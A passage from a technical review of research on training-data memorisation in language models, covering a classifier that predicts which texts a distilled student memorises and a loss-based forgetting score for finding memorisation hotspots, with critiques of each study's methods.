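- a baseline of the student's size, trained on the texts in the ordinary way

In the 50-token test, the teacher had memorised 0.33% of the texts, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%, or 706 texts.

Borkar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which texts the student would memorise. Its inputs were the teacher's and the baseline's perplexity on each text (low when a model predicts the text well), the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and how much a standard program could compress the text. The classifier separated the 706 texts from others with an AUC of 0.9997.

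Lower divergence between the teacher and the baseline went with memorisation, so agreement between them was a sign of it. But a classifier that used only the teacher's perplexity and the compressed length did just as well as the full classifier, with an AUC of 0.9998. Compressed length was by far the strongest predictor in the full classifier. The memorised texts were mostly repetitive or formulaic. Such text would be easy for both models to predict, so their agreement may add no further information.

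The baseline has the same size, initial weights and training texts as the student, so comparing the two shows the effect of distillation. The comparison doesn't control for exposure, because all three models trained on all the texts. That would require a baseline trained without the text in question. Without one, we can't tell how many of the 706 texts the student could have completed if it hadn't trained on them, and Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that the number could be large.

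The near-perfect score also comes from a sample with one memorised text for every three others. The classifier found every memorised text, and 99.2% of its flags were right, which implies it wrongly flagged about 0.28% of the others. At that rate, it would raise about 2,800 false alarms across the full million texts, and only about 20% of its flags would be right.

When Borkar and colleagues trained the baseline from three seeds, all three runs memorised a common core of texts. The larger Pythia models also memorised most of the texts that the smaller ones had. But models from the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 families, trained on the same texts, had no memorised texts in common, and each family predicted the others' memorised texts poorly.

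This differs from classifiers that fit their training data completely, where every network trained on an example gives its training label. Language models reproduce only a tiny fraction of their training texts, so models trained on the same texts can still disagree about a memorised one at the end of training. The families also divide text into tokens differently, so 50 tokens don't cover the same words in each, which may explain part of the difference.

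### Forgetting measured by loss

Patel and Shanbhag (2025), in *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions*, adapt forgetting events to generators, which have no class label to get right or wrong. They count a forgetting event when the loss on a text is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ in one epoch and above it in the next. With $\ell_{t,i}$ as the loss on text $i$ at epoch $t$, the score over $T$ epochs is

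$$m_i=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf 1[\ell_{t,i}<\varepsilon\ \text{and}\ \ell_{t+1,i}>\varepsilon]$$

They also average each text's loss over the early epochs to measure its difficulty. They call texts with a low early loss but many forgetting events "hotspots", and remove them or give them less weight in training.

In one experiment, a small language model was trained on artificial text containing planted unique sequences. Removing the 5% of texts with the highest scores cut the extractable share of planted sequences from 100% to 40%. The paper's abstract instead reports a reduction of over 40% after removing 10% of texts.

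They also trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles with two planted sequences. Halving the hotspots' weight reduced leakage by 30%. But they measured leakage by how well the model recalled held-out text, which it can't have memorised unless its training data also contained copies.

The GPT-2 experiment lasted only three epochs, so a text could have at most one forgetting event, and its score could only be 0 or 0.5. The threshold was a loss of 4.7055. If this is the usual average per token, a model at the threshold gives the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 110, far lower than it would need to recite the text.

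A text with losses of 4.9, 4.6 and 4.8 would score 0.5, while one with losses of 4.9, 3.0 and 0.1 would score zero, although the model could probably reproduce much of it. Like forgetting counts in classifiers, the score therefore misses examples that the model learns and does not forget.

Patel and Shanbhag also argue mathematically that a high influence on training implies a high score. Their proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights (one with a single valley), which isn't true of deep networks. The claim is also hard to reconcile with texts that the model never learns, which can keep causing large weight updates but score zero because their loss never falls below the threshold. In their experiments, they don't compare the score with retraining, or with removing the same number of texts at random.
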